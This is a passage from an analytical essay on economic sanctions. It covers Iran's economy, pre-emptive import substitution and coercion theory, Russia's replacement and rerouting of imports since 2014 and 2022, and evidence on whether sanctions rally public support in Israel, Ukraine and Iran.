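Iran has been under sanctions of varying severity since 1979, so its firms should have had plenty of time to adapt. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021) estimates the overall effect of sanctions on Iran's currency, prices and output between 1989 and 2020, controlling for factors such as oil prices and growth abroad. Because Iran's recent history doesn't divide cleanly into periods with and without sanctions, the paper uses an index of their intensity, built from daily coverage in six newspapers.

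They found that sanctions weakened the currency, raised inflation and reduced output. Iran's economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, and they estimate that it could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent without sanctions. Over thirty years, that extra growth would make the economy between a third and three-quarters larger. The estimate is uncertain, partly because their model leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in output growth unexplained, and they advise caution. It also includes damage from corruption and bad policy that sanctions encouraged, which they could not separate from the direct losses.

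Some industries grew anyway. Oil and gas fell from 96 per cent of Iran's exports in 1979 to about 60 per cent in 2018, as sales of petrochemicals, light manufactures and farm products increased. Laudati and Pesaran also think American sanctions probably contributed to the rapid rise of technology companies such as Digikala, an online shop, and Snapp, a ride-hailing service.

The evidence for these gains is much weaker than the evidence for the losses. Laudati and Pesaran remark on the new industries but don't estimate how they would have done without sanctions. The industries might have grown anyway, since other oil exporters have also tried to diversify their exports and online shops have spread almost everywhere. Iran did have two advantages that fit the mechanism, its own oil and gas to turn into petrochemicals and a large home market for online services that American companies were not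 free to enter. A country imposing sanctions might worry most about substitution in Iran's arms industry, but Laudati and Pesaran leave out military spending.

Sanctions also seem to have damaged the supply of skills needed for future substitution. Laudati and Pesaran found that the number of secondary schools and teachers fell after new waves of sanctions, possibly because the government had less oil money to spend on them. A country may therefore manage to replace some imports now but be less able to replace others later.

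### Replacing an import and matching it

Figures for import substitution usually measure the share of a product made at home, and give little information about whether it is as good as the import. Suppose the home-made pump breaks down twice as often as the foreign one. A farmer who would have paid 150 for the foreign pump may pay only 120 for this one, and the firm will not make it because it costs 130 to produce. If the government then orders every state farm to buy it, home production will reach 100 per cent of the market, but the fields will be drier than before.

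A better test is whether buyers who are free to choose still prefer the home product once imports return. Exports are another test, since foreign customers have no patriotic reason to accept an inferior product. French cotton did fairly well on exports. But the blockade probably did not help by pushing firms towards better machines, since Juhász found that the share of newer models did not grow any faster in the more protected departments. The spinners seem to have expanded with much the same equipment and improved with practice.

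Rhodesian manufacturers exported little, but this does not show that their goods were bad, because sanctions were also meant to stop them from selling abroad. The goods they could not make are better evidence of their limits. By 1971 people said that a wealthy white household could furnish its home entirely with local goods, but the airline had no local substitute for the Boeing 737s it could not buy.

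How much a substitute's lower quality matters depends on the sender's aim. If the sender wants to stop a country from draining its fields, a domestic pump that breaks down twice as often can still drain them, so the export control has mostly failed. But if the fields need a pump that runs for a month without stopping, a poor substitute may be useless.

### Building a substitute before the cut-off

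In the examples so far, the cut-off comes first, but a government that expects one may start producing the goods at home while imports are still cheap. Though wasteful, this can make sense even if the cut-off never happens, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant power, or hegemon, controls inputs other countries need and can threaten to withhold them unless those countries make concessions. The most it can demand is the difference between a buyer's gains with and without access to the inputs. Other governments can reduce that difference in advance by subsidising a home alternative or restricting use of the foreign product.

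For example, the pump is worth 150 to the farmer and costs 100, so he gains 50 by importing it. The table shows how he would fare if the foreign supplier's government threatened to stop the sale, depending on what else he could buy.

| What the farmer could buy instead | His gain from buying it | The most the other government could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| A home-made pump at 130 | 20 | 30 |
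| A third-country pump at 115 | 35 | 15 |

A home factory ready to produce at 130 reduces what the foreign government can demand by 20 per pump, even if the factory never sells a pump. It may therefore be worth subsidising when no sanctions exist. The third-country supplier gives better protection for less money, provided it would not join the sanctions. So a state that expects a broad coalition against it has more reason to build at home than one in a dispute with a single supplier.

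Clayton and colleagues add that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as its share of a market approaches 100 per cent. A hegemon with 95 per cent of the supply of an input has far more power over a medium-sized country than one with 85 per cent, because the extra tenth of the market gives that country enough alternative supply. A government can therefore become much more secure by finding a second source for a few crucial inputs, without trying to make everything itself.

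A state could save money by waiting for the cut-off before building its factory, but the first months may be very expensive. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, Elliott and Jackson (2025) give the example of a shock that makes production in a $500 billion computer chip market 5 per cent less efficient. The long-run loss is about $25 billion, since the world can pay a little more and adjust. In the short run, a 5 per cent shortage of chips can stop 5 per cent of the production of everything that contains them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much. The short-run figure is close to a worst case, since it assumes that manufacturers can't redirect the remaining chips to their most valuable uses or switch to another kind. But Elliott and Jackson note that stocks run out quickly and that new sources can take months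 or years to appear.

Building substitutes before a cut-off happens can leave everyone poorer. In the simplest version of the model by Clayton and colleagues, which deals with payment systems and other financial services, a shared system becomes more useful as more countries join it. Each government builds its own to escape the hegemon's pressure and ignores how its departure makes the shared system less useful to the rest. All of them end up leaving, and every country is worse off than if nobody had tried coercion or prepared for it. The hegemon loses too, because it can't threaten to withdraw a service that nobody uses. It can do better by accepting limits on its power to coerce, provided other governments believe it will keep to them.

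This is a theory about incentives. The researchers also use trade data to estimate which industries give the United States and China the most power over other countries. They find that American power comes largely from finance and Chinese power almost entirely from manufacturing. Those estimates don't test whether governments build factories because they fear coercion. A government might subsidise the same factory to create jobs or to favour an owner with political connections.

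Rhodesia knew it was about to declare independence, so it prepared for sanctions. Bond quotes an economist who supported Smith's party boasting that officials had moved well over half of the country's reserves out of London hours before the declaration. The CIA thought that much of the chrome ore sold to South African companies in 1965 had gone into a stockpile in Mozambique, also in preparation for sanctions.

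Preparation of this kind makes it harder to judge whether sanctions have backfired. If a factory was already under construction when sanctions were imposed, the sanctions did not cause it, but fear of them may have. The same problem arises with China's chip industry. The right comparison is with what the target would have built if it had never expected the sender to cut it off.

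## What has Russia replaced since 2014 and 2022?

Russia began trying to do without Western goods in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, and the need became far more urgent after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It has done best with food. For most technology it has turned to other countries, mainly China, and in a few fields it has had to make do with less.

### A programme older than the main sanctions

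On 14 May 2014 Putin gave his government three instructions on import substitution. It had until August to assess where Russian industry and farms could replace imports competitively. By September it had to list goods that public bodies could buy only from members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, and by October it had to produce plans for 2014 and 2015.

Connolly and Hanson (2016), in *Import Substitution and Economic Sovereignty in Russia*, point out that these instructions came before the sanctions that mattered most to the economy. By May, Western governments had frozen some Russians' assets and barred them from travelling, but had not yet imposed the "sectoral" sanctions on whole branches of the economy. Connolly and Hanson acknowledge that Russian leaders may have seen those coming, but the programme can't have been simply a response to them.

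The official records of that spring, however, suggest that Ukraine was the first supplier Moscow prepared to lose. When Putin met his ministers on 19 March to discuss slow growth, they blamed a lack of investment, and the record mentions neither sanctions nor import substitution. Import substitution came up at a meeting with military leaders on 9 April, but only because Ukraine might stop supplying parts to Russian arms factories.

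The programme also had older motives. Between 2006 and 2013, imports rose from 8.5 to 14.7 per cent of Russian producers' costs, and from 13.4 to 36.5 per cent in machine-building. Official strategies for food and medicines had called for more domestic production since about 2009, although Putin said in 2009 that replacing imports made no sense if Russia could buy them cheaply. Connolly and Hanson think he and his officials were genuinely concerned about economic sovereignty. The economist Sergei Guriev, whom they discuss, thinks the leadership presented Russia's isolation as the plan all along because it needed to justify what its own policies had caused. The date of the instructions doesn't show which view is right, because Russia had annexed Crimea two months earlier. On either account, the sectoral sanctions were only one of several causes of the programme.

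The government planned 2,059 import-substitution projects in 19 branches of the economy for 2016 to 2020. A new commission, which first met in August 2015, set out to stop state companies, and large private ones with state support, from importing machinery when a local equivalent existed. Public bodies could no longer buy a foreign medicine if at least two suppliers within the bloc offered an equivalent. A state fund lent 20 billion roubles ($328 million) to 59 projects in 2015, an average of about $5.6 million each. It charged 5 per cent interest when inflation was above 10 per cent, so borrowers would repay less in real terms than they had received.

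Putin also wanted approved producers to pay no profits tax and to sell 30 per cent of their output to the state without competitive tenders. He saw no need to make this support depend on exports. Without the export test that French cotton had passed, a firm with a guaranteed buyer at home can look successful even if it doesn't improve.

The programme also spread its money thinly. Putin spoke of 2.5 trillion roubles, about 3 per cent of a year's national output, without saying over what period. That was only about a third more than the 1.88 trillion roubles the government allocated to arms orders in 2015 alone, and it had to cover agriculture and most of industry outside oil, gas, metals and timber.

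### Why food did better than machinery

Food is the programme's best-known success, but three things changed for Russian farmers at about the same time. Moscow banned many Western foods in August 2014, the rouble lost much of its value, and Western governments tightened their sanctions. The Western sanctions did not restrict cheese sales to Russia, so if they helped its dairies, they did so indirectly, by weakening the rouble or provoking the ban.

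The other two effects, from the weaker rouble and the import ban, are hard to tell apart. Suppose a kilo of imported cheese costs $10 and a Russian dairy needs 500 roubles to make the same cheese. At 40 roubles to the dollar, the import costs 400 roubles and the dairy can't compete. If the rouble falls to 60, the import costs 600 and the dairy can undercut it without a ban. If the rouble stays at 40 and the government bans the import, the dairy can also sell its cheese, provided that no other country sells cheese for less than 500. When both happen, the dairy makes more cheese, and we can't tell from its output figures which change was responsible.

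The weaker rouble probably protected Russian producers more broadly, because it raised the price of food imports from every country, while the ban excluded only some suppliers. The rouble's fall also had more to do with oil than with sanctions, if Connolly and Hanson are right that the currency's strength is closely linked to the oil price. They cite an estimate that each $10 fall in the oil price cuts Russian output by 0.8 per cent over a year. Oil fell by about $50 between mid-2014 and mid-2015, which implies a 4 per cent loss and would account for most of that year's recession.

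Farming grew in 2014 and 2015 while most other industries struggled. Connolly and Hanson decline to guess how it would have done with a stronger rouble and worse weather. They report that crops, pigs and poultry expanded but the numbers of beef and dairy cattle fell, even though the ban and the weak rouble protected beef and milk too. The geographer Natalya Zubarevich attributed this to how long investors must wait to recover their money. Pigs and poultry pay back fairly quickly, whereas cattle take five to seven years, and nobody could be sure that a ban first announced for one year would last that long. Herd size is only a rough guide to output, since fewer cows can give more milk, but the pattern fits the earlier example of the pump maker who won't build a factory if foreign pumps may soon return.

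Simachev and Fedyunina (2024), in *Import Substitutions and the Western Sanctions in the Russian Economy*, found ambiguous evidence of import substitution across industries after 2014, but positive evidence in agriculture and food processing. They also found that the 2014 sanctions had little effect on long-term trends in Russia's technological development.

Russian consumers paid for some of this success. The fall of the rouble set off a burst of inflation that reduced real incomes, and the ban probably raised the prices of the affected foods further by removing suppliers that shops had preferred. Russia also still imported roughly $10 billion worth of food in the first quarter of 2026, 7 per cent more than a year earlier.

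Machinery was harder to replace. *Import Dependence and Import Substitution in Russian Manufacturing* (Simachev, Kuzyk and Zudin, 2016) reports a survey of managers at 658 manufacturers in September and October 2015. About 85 per cent of the firms used imported products, technologies or services. Imports made up no more than a fifth of production costs for almost two-thirds, yet about two-thirds considered themselves significantly dependent on imports, mainly for machinery and equipment. A factory can spend little on imported machines and still be unable to run without them.

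The main reason managers gave for importing was that no Russian equivalent existed. A ban or a weak currency helps producers who are already close to competing, as many Russian farms were, but it does much less for a product that nobody in the country makes. Where an equivalent existed, managers complained that it was poor or did not meet their technical requirements. High-tech and successful firms tended to depend most on imports, so restrictions on imported machines would have hurt some of Russia's best manufacturers. The survey deliberately over-represented large firms and industries the government wanted to help, so its percentages don't describe Russian manufacturing as a whole.

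Protection also seems to have raised prices. In 2015, prices in state contracts rose by 55 per cent for road graders, 59 per cent for minibuses and 82 per cent for trailers. Critics blamed the loss of foreign competition, though the weak rouble must have contributed by making imported parts more expensive.

Progress was also hard to measure. A car plant that buys all its assemblies from Russian suppliers can report that it has replaced its imports, even if those suppliers import the parts inside. Connolly and Hanson cite reports that the car industry had long concealed imports this way and did so more once import substitution became a political priority.

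### What Russian factories replaced after 2022

The sanctions of 2022 were much wider, and this time technology was a main target. In *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* (2024), Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), compares domestic production with imports for 22 technology products and also uses surveys of Russian companies. *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds* (Aris, 2024) gives the results for each product group, from data for January 2017 to March 2024.

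| Result | Products | What happened | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced at home | 6 | Imports fell and home production rose strongly | Alarms, thermostats, lead-acid batteries, parts for computers |
| Partly replaced | 2 | Home production rose by less than imports fell | Printed circuit boards, parts for electric motors and generators |
| Little change | 5 | Supply stayed about the same | Plastic cards with a magnetic stripe, electric batteries |
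| Fell short | 9 | Imports fell and home production did not make up the loss | Integrated circuits, single-phase motors, coaxial cables |

Russian factories had fully replaced the lost imports in about a quarter of the cases, and supply had shrunk in half of them, counting the two partial replacements. That quarter may be an overestimate, because for most of the six successes Simola had only the value of production, which rises with prices. If the value of thermostats produced doubles while their price rises by 30 per cent, output has risen by only 54 per cent. She argues that inflation can't explain all of the growth, because for some products the value rose by between 100 and 700 per cent in two years.

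The sanctions don't explain every change either. Production of one kind of halogen lamp collapsed in 2021, before the invasion, and Russia began replacing parts for electric motors the same year. The data show these changes because they start in 2017, and a comparison of 2022 with 2024 would have missed them.

A product's complexity did not predict whether Russian factories could replace it. They failed to replace coaxial cables, which are simple, but succeeded with fairly complex radio equipment. The radio makers may have succeeded because they already had a plant and a military customer, but Simola could not draw a clear conclusion about why some products were replaced and others were not. She also warns that 22 products are too few to represent the whole electronics industry.

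Russian firms probably made the easiest replacements first. According to Re: Russia, a website that covers Russian politics and economics, 36 per cent of firms in one Russian survey had increased import substitution over the previous year. They began with goods that already had a Russian version, though it had been worse value than the import. Such early progress soon runs out, much as it did in Rhodesia once idle factories were back in use.

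Later results support this. Simola (2026), in *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution*, concludes that heavy investment in priority industries has brought only limited progress. In many industries, output has fallen and dependence on imports has increased.

### Buying from someone else

In most cases Russian companies looked abroad for replacements first. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion, so *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) estimated Russian imports by adding up the exports to Russia that 86 other countries reported. These "mirror statistics" miss some trade, because they leave out countries such as Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, and because smugglers don't declare their goods accurately.

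Russia's total imports fell sharply in spring 2022 and returned to their pre-war value about a year later. But in the first half of 2023, imports of "high-priority battlefield items" were still worth about 40 per cent less than in the first half of 2021, and imports of other goods with both military and civilian uses were worth about 30 per cent less. Imports of other sanctioned technology had returned to their earlier value.

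Individual products differed widely from the averages. Russia could find hardly any alternative suppliers of navigation instruments, and imports of them almost stopped. But imports of metal-cutting lathes and of machines for making semiconductors each more than doubled in value.

Higher prices account for part of these values. Simola found that Chinese and Turkish exporters had raised prices for Russia much more than for their other customers. The Russian military has admitted that sanctions made microelectronic components 30 per cent more expensive (Facon 2026, *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*). If the price of every sanctioned product had risen that much, the same spending would buy 23 per cent fewer goods, and the 40 per cent fall in the value of battlefield items would mean a 54 per cent fall in quantity. The actual increases varied by product, but Russia clearly received fewer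 goods than the dollar totals suggest.

Other researchers think Russia has adapted better. Facon cites an estimate by economists at CEPII, a French research institute, that imports from countries outside the sanctions coalition have fully made up for the loss of a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of strategic ones. This estimate and Simola's figures could both be right, because a count of replaced products gives a minor component as much weight as an essential one. CEPII's economists also found that most of the extra cost came from the bargaining power of the new suppliers, who knew that Russian buyers had few alternatives.

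Some of the rerouted goods were Western. Exports of sanctioned technology from Central Asia and the Caucasus to Russia grew more than tenfold in some categories, far beyond what those countries could have made themselves. Kyrgyzstan supplied 34 per cent of Russia's imports of one type of integrated circuit. But the two groups of countries whose exports grew fastest, in Central Asia and the Caucasus and in south-eastern Europe, each supplied only 4 to 8 per cent of sanctioned technology, despite the attention these routes attracted.

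The Financial Times' *Russia struggles to shake reliance on foreign technology imports* cites a Kyiv School of Economics study that put China's share of Russia's imported microelectronics at 90 per cent in 2023. The school is in a country at war with Russia, but Simola's independent estimate for a wider range of technology is not far below that, at 70 to 80 per cent.

Some of the goods Russia imports from China were made elsewhere. Simola cites research suggesting that 55 per cent of the semiconductors Russia imported from China came originally from other countries. This matters for sanctions policy because a Western government can put pressure on a company that resells American chips, but has much less influence over a Chinese factory selling its own products to Russia.

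Russia has largely exchanged one dominant group of suppliers for another. China has not cut it off, but Russia now depends on China for nine-tenths of its imported microelectronics and can't safely offend the Chinese government, a weakness that economic sovereignty was supposed to prevent.

Some home production has since proved fragile as the rouble has strengthened. Re: Russia's *The Military Economy Has Contracted Dutch Disease* describes how the currency rose further in early 2026, when war in the Gulf raised the price of oil. The rouble had already strengthened from 102 to 79 to the dollar over the previous year, and by the end of May it stood at 71, about its level before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A $10,000 Chinese lathe therefore fell in price from 1.02 million roubles to 710,000, so a Russian lathe priced at 900,000 would have gone from being cheaper than the Chinese one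 to being more expensive.

Imports of goods rose by 6 per cent in the first quarter, and imports of machinery, equipment and vehicles by 12 per cent. China's sales to Russia grew by about $5 billion while Russia's total imports grew by only $4 billion, so Chinese goods were also replacing goods from other countries. China's share of Russian imports rose from 36 to 42 per cent. Re: Russia calls the rise in imports "reverse import substitution". The rise supports the view that the weak rouble had caused some of the import substitution that officials credited to their programme, although other things changed in the same months.

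### What officials and employers reported by 2026

Russian officials have been more candid in private than in public. An internal economy ministry assessment from February 2025, seen by the Financial Times, described Russia as critically dependent on imports for machinery, drones and energy production, and set out a plan to change that by 2030. The plan would raise the share of companies in key sectors that use Russian software from 46 per cent in 2024 to 80 per cent in 2030, and more than double research spending to 2 per cent of national output. Alexandra Prokopenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center thought the targets looked like "a fantasy for Putin rather than a realistic plan".

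The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin's Plans for Import Substitution Are Collapsing* (2026), which seems to describe the same assessment, gives figures for more sectors. It puts "technological independence" at 15 per cent for high-speed rail and 30 per cent for shipbuilding and for energy, against 2030 targets of 70 to 90 per cent for strategic industries. The service has an obvious interest in choosing the worst numbers, and Russia's industry ministry has an interest in choosing the best. The ministry reported 70 per cent independence for oil and gas equipment in 2024 and promised 90 per cent by 2030, according to Interfax's *Level of technological independence of oil and gas engineering to increase* (2025).

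Both sides' figures may be accurate and still mislead, because a percentage of independence depends on what officials count. According to *російська промисловість імітує імпортозаміщення, деградуючи технологічно*, a Ukrainian intelligence statement reposted by the Kharkiv news site Ves Kharkov, Russian production makes up 70 per cent of the finished machine tool, but the industry still imports 80 to 95 per cent of its computer controls and sensors. An official could report either number, but the second is the better measure of what a cut-off would do, because a modern machine tool cannot work without its controls.

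Officials can also lower the targets. According to Ukrainian intelligence, cited in Censor.NET's *Імпортозаміщення в Росії не спрацювало*, the Russian government cut its target for Russian-made equipment in state projects from 80 to 58.7 per cent on 9 July 2026. This claim deserves more trust than most from that source because others can check the government strategy. Simola told the Financial Times that officials had already dropped some requirements because no Russian alternative existed, and that in some cases people had relabelled Chinese goods as Russian.

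In July 2026 the main employers' association, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, published its own survey. For machine tools and equipment, 45 per cent of firms reported a high need to replace imports and 7 per cent a critical need. For components, the figures were 38 and 7 per cent. Gazeta.ru covered the survey under the headline *Половина компаний в России не нашла замены зарубежным станкам* (2026) ("Half of companies in Russia have found no replacement for foreign machine tools"), which is slightly different from what the survey found. A firm that had bought a Chinese machine but wanted a Russian one could report a high or critical need, so the combined 52 per cent for machine tools is not a count of idle factories.

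The best evidence that purchasing has changed comes from the same survey, in which Russian products rose from 30 per cent of firms' purchases in 2022 to 53 per cent. Another 40 per cent came from countries that Moscow regards as friendly, leaving about 7 per cent from elsewhere. The survey gives little information about where the parts inside the Russian products came from, and the employers' association has an interest in state support for its members. But the figures suggest that home production and trade diversion have both grown a good deal. Firms said that a shortage of engineers, expensive credit and dependence on foreign designs were holding them back.

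Mikhail Goncharov, who runs the pancake restaurant chain Teremok, told Kommersant's *Станки завязались на заграничных гайках* that he had bought only Russian griddles for two years and was happy with them, but that Chinese espresso machines were not yet as good as Italian ones. A laundry owner said that her German machines had worked without fault for sixteen years, but original spare parts were expensive and her service company would not guarantee Russian ones.

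### Six sectors compared

The result varies across the economy, and several sectors combine substitution with diversion. For example, a Russian factory may assemble the final product from Chinese parts, so domestic production replaces the imported product while the parts come from a new foreign supplier.

| Sector | Position by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Crops, pork and poultry expanded after 2014, while cattle numbers fell in the first years | Mostly substitution, helped by a weak rouble |
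| Software | 46 per cent of firms in key sectors used Russian software in 2024, but gaps remain in large business and engineering systems | Partial substitution |
| Machine tools | More assembly in Russia, with imported controls and sensors | Diversion, with shallow substitution |
| Microelectronics | China supplies about 90 per cent of imports, and Russian plants make only old types of chip | Diversion, with shortages of advanced chips |
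| Aircraft | Airlines smuggle spare parts and await Russian-built airliners | Shortage |
| Drones | Much higher output, from mostly foreign parts | Substitution in assembly, diversion in parts |

Money alone has not let Russia catch up in microelectronics. Engineers label generations of chips in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and more capable chips. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (2026), Russian plants can make 90 nm chips, while the most advanced American plants are at about 4 nm and Chinese ones at about 7. The chip designer Baikal Electronics tried to have a processor made at 65 nm, a process Intel used in the mid-2000s, but gave up in November 2025 because it could not get enough components. Russia has no machines of its own for printing finer circuits, and sanctions make foreign ones hard to buy.

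Russia's government plans to spend 250 billion roubles ($3.26 billion) on its chip industry between 2026 and 2028, while China invested about $50 billion in its own in 2024 alone. Sanctions have made it harder for Russia to catch up, but it was already behind because its Soviet-era chip industry collapsed in the early 1990s, when it had to compete with imports.

Airliners are the clearest case of shortage. The MC-21, a modern mid-sized jet, was designed with many Western components, so its makers had to redesign it after 2022. They began testing new prototypes in 2025. Rostec, the state company behind it, said it would complete certification of the MC-21 and a second airliner, the SJ-100, by the end of 2026. The delay is a real loss even if the MC-21 eventually enters service. Meanwhile, Russian airlines have returned mothballed aircraft to service and relied on smugglers for parts.

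Russian firms may still depend on foreign software, even though it should be easier to replace because programmers don't need an imported factory. The 46 per cent figure counts firms that use any Russian software, some of which may still use foreign software as well. InternetUA's *Російське імпортозаміщення провалилося* (2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that Russian firms still lack full substitutes for large business-management systems and complex engineering programs. Ukrainian intelligence also says that their spending on foreign IT services rose by almost a third in the second quarter of 2026, to 75 billion roubles, partly because they could no longer import enough servers and had to rent computing power abroad.

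In late 2025 the state-backed messaging service Max had 19 million daily users in Russia, compared with 81 million for WhatsApp, even though the authorities had tried to block or restrict Max's foreign rivals.

### The arms industry and the case for resilience

The best argument that Russia's programme worked is its weapons production, which was also the sanctions' main target. Facon reports that output has grown in many categories, including artillery shells, missiles, tanks and air-defence systems, and that some companies have built new workshops. The government had responded to the 2014 sanctions with two programmes to replace military parts, one for components from Ukraine and the other for more than 800 items from the West. By September 2025, Ukrainian officials were finding more Russian and Belarusian electronics in missile wreckage, and described them as worse than Western parts but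 good enough to work. Ukrainian intelligence also accepts that Russia can still supply its priority industries, which carries more weight because it comes from an opponent.

Yet much of the growth came from government spending on weapons for the war rather than from import substitution. Defence firms could offer up to twice the national median wage, and they recruited thousands of workers from other industries. Civilian manufacturers did worse. According to BOFIT (2026), machinery output fell by 6 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025 and electrical equipment by 5 per cent, with excavators down 24 per cent and washing machines 22 per cent. Russia's statistics agency has also begun using 2023 as the base year for its production index, which gives military industries more weight and makes total output look stronger than civilian output is.

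The weapons also rely on foreign parts. The Kh-101 cruise missile can contain more than 50 of them, some from American chipmakers. In mid-2025 Ukrainian analysts took apart a new Russian drone, the Delta, and found that its engine, batteries, cameras, processors and other main parts were all Chinese. Russia's drone makers also benefited from Iranian technology and know-how. The most successful new branch of Russian industry therefore assembles foreign parts in large numbers.

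Facon thinks the Russian arms industry is more likely to degrade slowly than to collapse. Manufacturers face counterfeit parts, unreliable deliveries and higher costs, which should make it harder to build advanced weapons. But the industry has long worked below the highest technical standards, and large numbers of mediocre shells are still useful in a war of attrition.

The higher output shows that the sanctions have not done enough to deny Russia weapons. It doesn't show that they have backfired, since without them Russia would have had the same war budget and cheaper, better components. The argument for backfire is stronger for 2014 than for 2022. Facon thinks arms makers probably began preparing for harsher sanctions in 2014 and used the years of looser controls to stockpile restricted goods. They also gained experience with front companies and false certificates, and relied heavily on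 that experience after the invasion.

Early, limited sanctions may therefore have made the later, severe ones less effective. But the 2014 sanctions also denied Russia some things, including two Mistral-class warships it had ordered from France. Without those sanctions, Russia would probably have entered the war with the warships and more Western machine tools, but with smaller stockpiles and less practice at smuggling.

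## Do sanctions rally people behind their government?

Making goods at home or buying them elsewhere limits the economic damage from sanctions. A government can limit the political damage too if people respond to foreign pressure by supporting it more. Sanctions often make people angry at the sender, but there is much less evidence that they make people think better of their own government. The two effects are easy to confuse because researchers call both a rally.

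### What counts as a rally

Studies of the rally effect measure four outcomes: approval of the leader or government, support for the policy in dispute, hostility to the sender, and turnout at pro-government events. One can change without the others.

A nurse in a country under sanctions might think the president is a thief and be glad to see him give up the disputed policy. She might also be furious with the foreign government whose sanctions have emptied her hospital's pharmacy, and march against the sanctions because her employer keeps a list of who attends. A researcher who measured hostility to the foreign government or turnout at marches would count her as part of a rally, but one who asked about her support for the president or his policy would not.

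These outcomes have different consequences for a sender that wants a concession. In the rule D > V + pR, public support for the policy raises V, the value of keeping it, and hostility to the sender may raise p, the expected chance of further conflict. Approval of the leader could make a concession more or less likely, since a popular leader can withstand hardship but can also survive an unpopular concession. A large turnout at a rally mostly helps the government against rivals at home by showing them that it can still draw a crowd.

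### Why pressure might unite people

The idea of a rally comes from research on American presidents. As Ghafouri recounts in *Who Rallies Around the Flag?* (2020), the political scientist John Mueller expected a president's popularity to rise after an event that was international, involved the president directly and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Sanctions are international, but the shortages and price rises they cause usually build up over months, so we should expect a weaker rally than after an attack.

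One explanation for rallies is group solidarity. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, draw on social identity theory, which holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to, especially when those groups are in conflict with others. They also mention research that attributes rallies to anger and a desire to retaliate. In both accounts, people unite without prompting from the government. But people can be proud of their country without supporting its president, so solidarity gives a better reason to expect hostility toward the country imposing sanctions than approval of the leader.

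Blame shifting affects how people interpret hardship. Suppose 50 per cent of people approve of a government before sanctions. The hardship would normally lower its approval by 15 points, but the government persuades some people that foreigners are responsible, so its approval falls by only 5 points, to 45 per cent. A researcher who compared people who had heard the government's explanation with people who had not might report that the explanation raised approval by about 10 points. That could be correct, even though the sanctions have left the government less popular than it was.

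Governments that control the media can shift blame more easily. About three-quarters of the countries under United Nations, American or European Union sanctions are authoritarian (von Soest 2023, *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*), and their governments control public discussion more tightly than democratic ones do. If rallies depended on that control, they would be rare in countries with a free press.

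### Israel and Ukraine

In Israel, which has a free press, a mild measure provoked a strong reaction. In 2015 the European Union decided that goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank should carry labels showing their origin, though shops could still sell them. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. The labels did little economic harm, so hardship is a poor explanation for the backlash. Rising violence between Israelis and Palestinians that autumn could have hardened opinion on its own, but it is less clear why it would have turned Israelis against Europe.

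Grossman and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, comparing the answers of groups who read descriptions with different types of sanctions and different senders. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other respects. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if the sender imposed a comprehensive boycott and they regarded the sender as a key strategic ally.

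The result fits Drezner's paradox, since a close ally is also the sender least likely to impose a full boycott.

During a dispute with Ukraine, Russia cut its gas exports to the country and the price of gas there rose sharply. Seitz and Zazzaro (2019), in *Sanctions and Public Opinion*, used data on people's political and economic preferences before and after the dispute. They compared people whose homes were connected to a centralised gas or heating system, and who therefore felt the price rise most, with people who felt it less.

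Suppose support for Western-style institutions rose from 40 to 52 per cent among people with the connection and from 40 to 45 per cent among everyone else. Both groups saw the same news and lived under the same government. Anything that affected them equally can't explain the extra 7 points, but the higher price might. The method doesn't measure any rally that the whole country shared, so it could understate the total effect.

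Seitz and Zazzaro found that people more exposed to the price rise were significantly more likely to shift towards the Western-style political and economic systems their government preferred. They consider this consistent with a rally effect. It is some of the better evidence for one, because it links a change of opinion to an actual loss. But people might have moved towards the government's position without liking the government any better. Those with high bills may have concluded that it was unwise to depend on Russian gas. Homes with central heating are also mostly in towns, where opinion could have been moving towards the West for other reasons.

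### Iran's tweets and surveys

Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025), in *Who rallies round the flag?*, analysed nearly 2 million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers during Donald Trump's first presidency. They estimated each tweet's attitude towards the government using supervised machine learning, which trains software on examples that people have already labelled. Comprehensive sanctions generally improved attitudes, even among the moderate opposition. Sanctions on particular people or organisations had a milder effect, whose size depended heavily on the target.

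Ghafouri's thesis, a similar earlier study, compared each account's average attitude to the state in the week of an event with its average the week before. Attitudes improved in three of the seven cases. The seven included the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement and the sanctions on the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, but also events that were not sanctions, such as Iran shooting down an American drone.

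Comparing one week with the next leaves little time for other things to change, but captures only the first reaction. Influencers are also a poor sample of the public, particularly in a country that blocks Twitter. If an opponent of the government condemns sanctions in much the same words as a minister, he may seem to have moved closer to the government when he has only criticised the United States.

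A shift among influential people can still matter. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes* argues that protests over economic hardship after 2018 failed largely because of brutal repression, but also because political elites and activists, including critics of the government, tended to rally behind it instead of supporting the protesters. If so, sanctions weakened the opposition when hardship gave people a reason to join it.

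Farzanegan and Gholipour studied ordinary Iranians using the World Values Survey, an international survey that repeats many of its questions every few years. They compared 2,667 people interviewed in 2005 with 1,499 interviewed in March and April 2020, when American sanctions were especially severe.

| Share of Iranian respondents who | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Were "very proud" to be Iranian | 62.8% | 83.5% |
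| Thought strong defence should be the country's main aim | 12.6% | 35.4% |
| Had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
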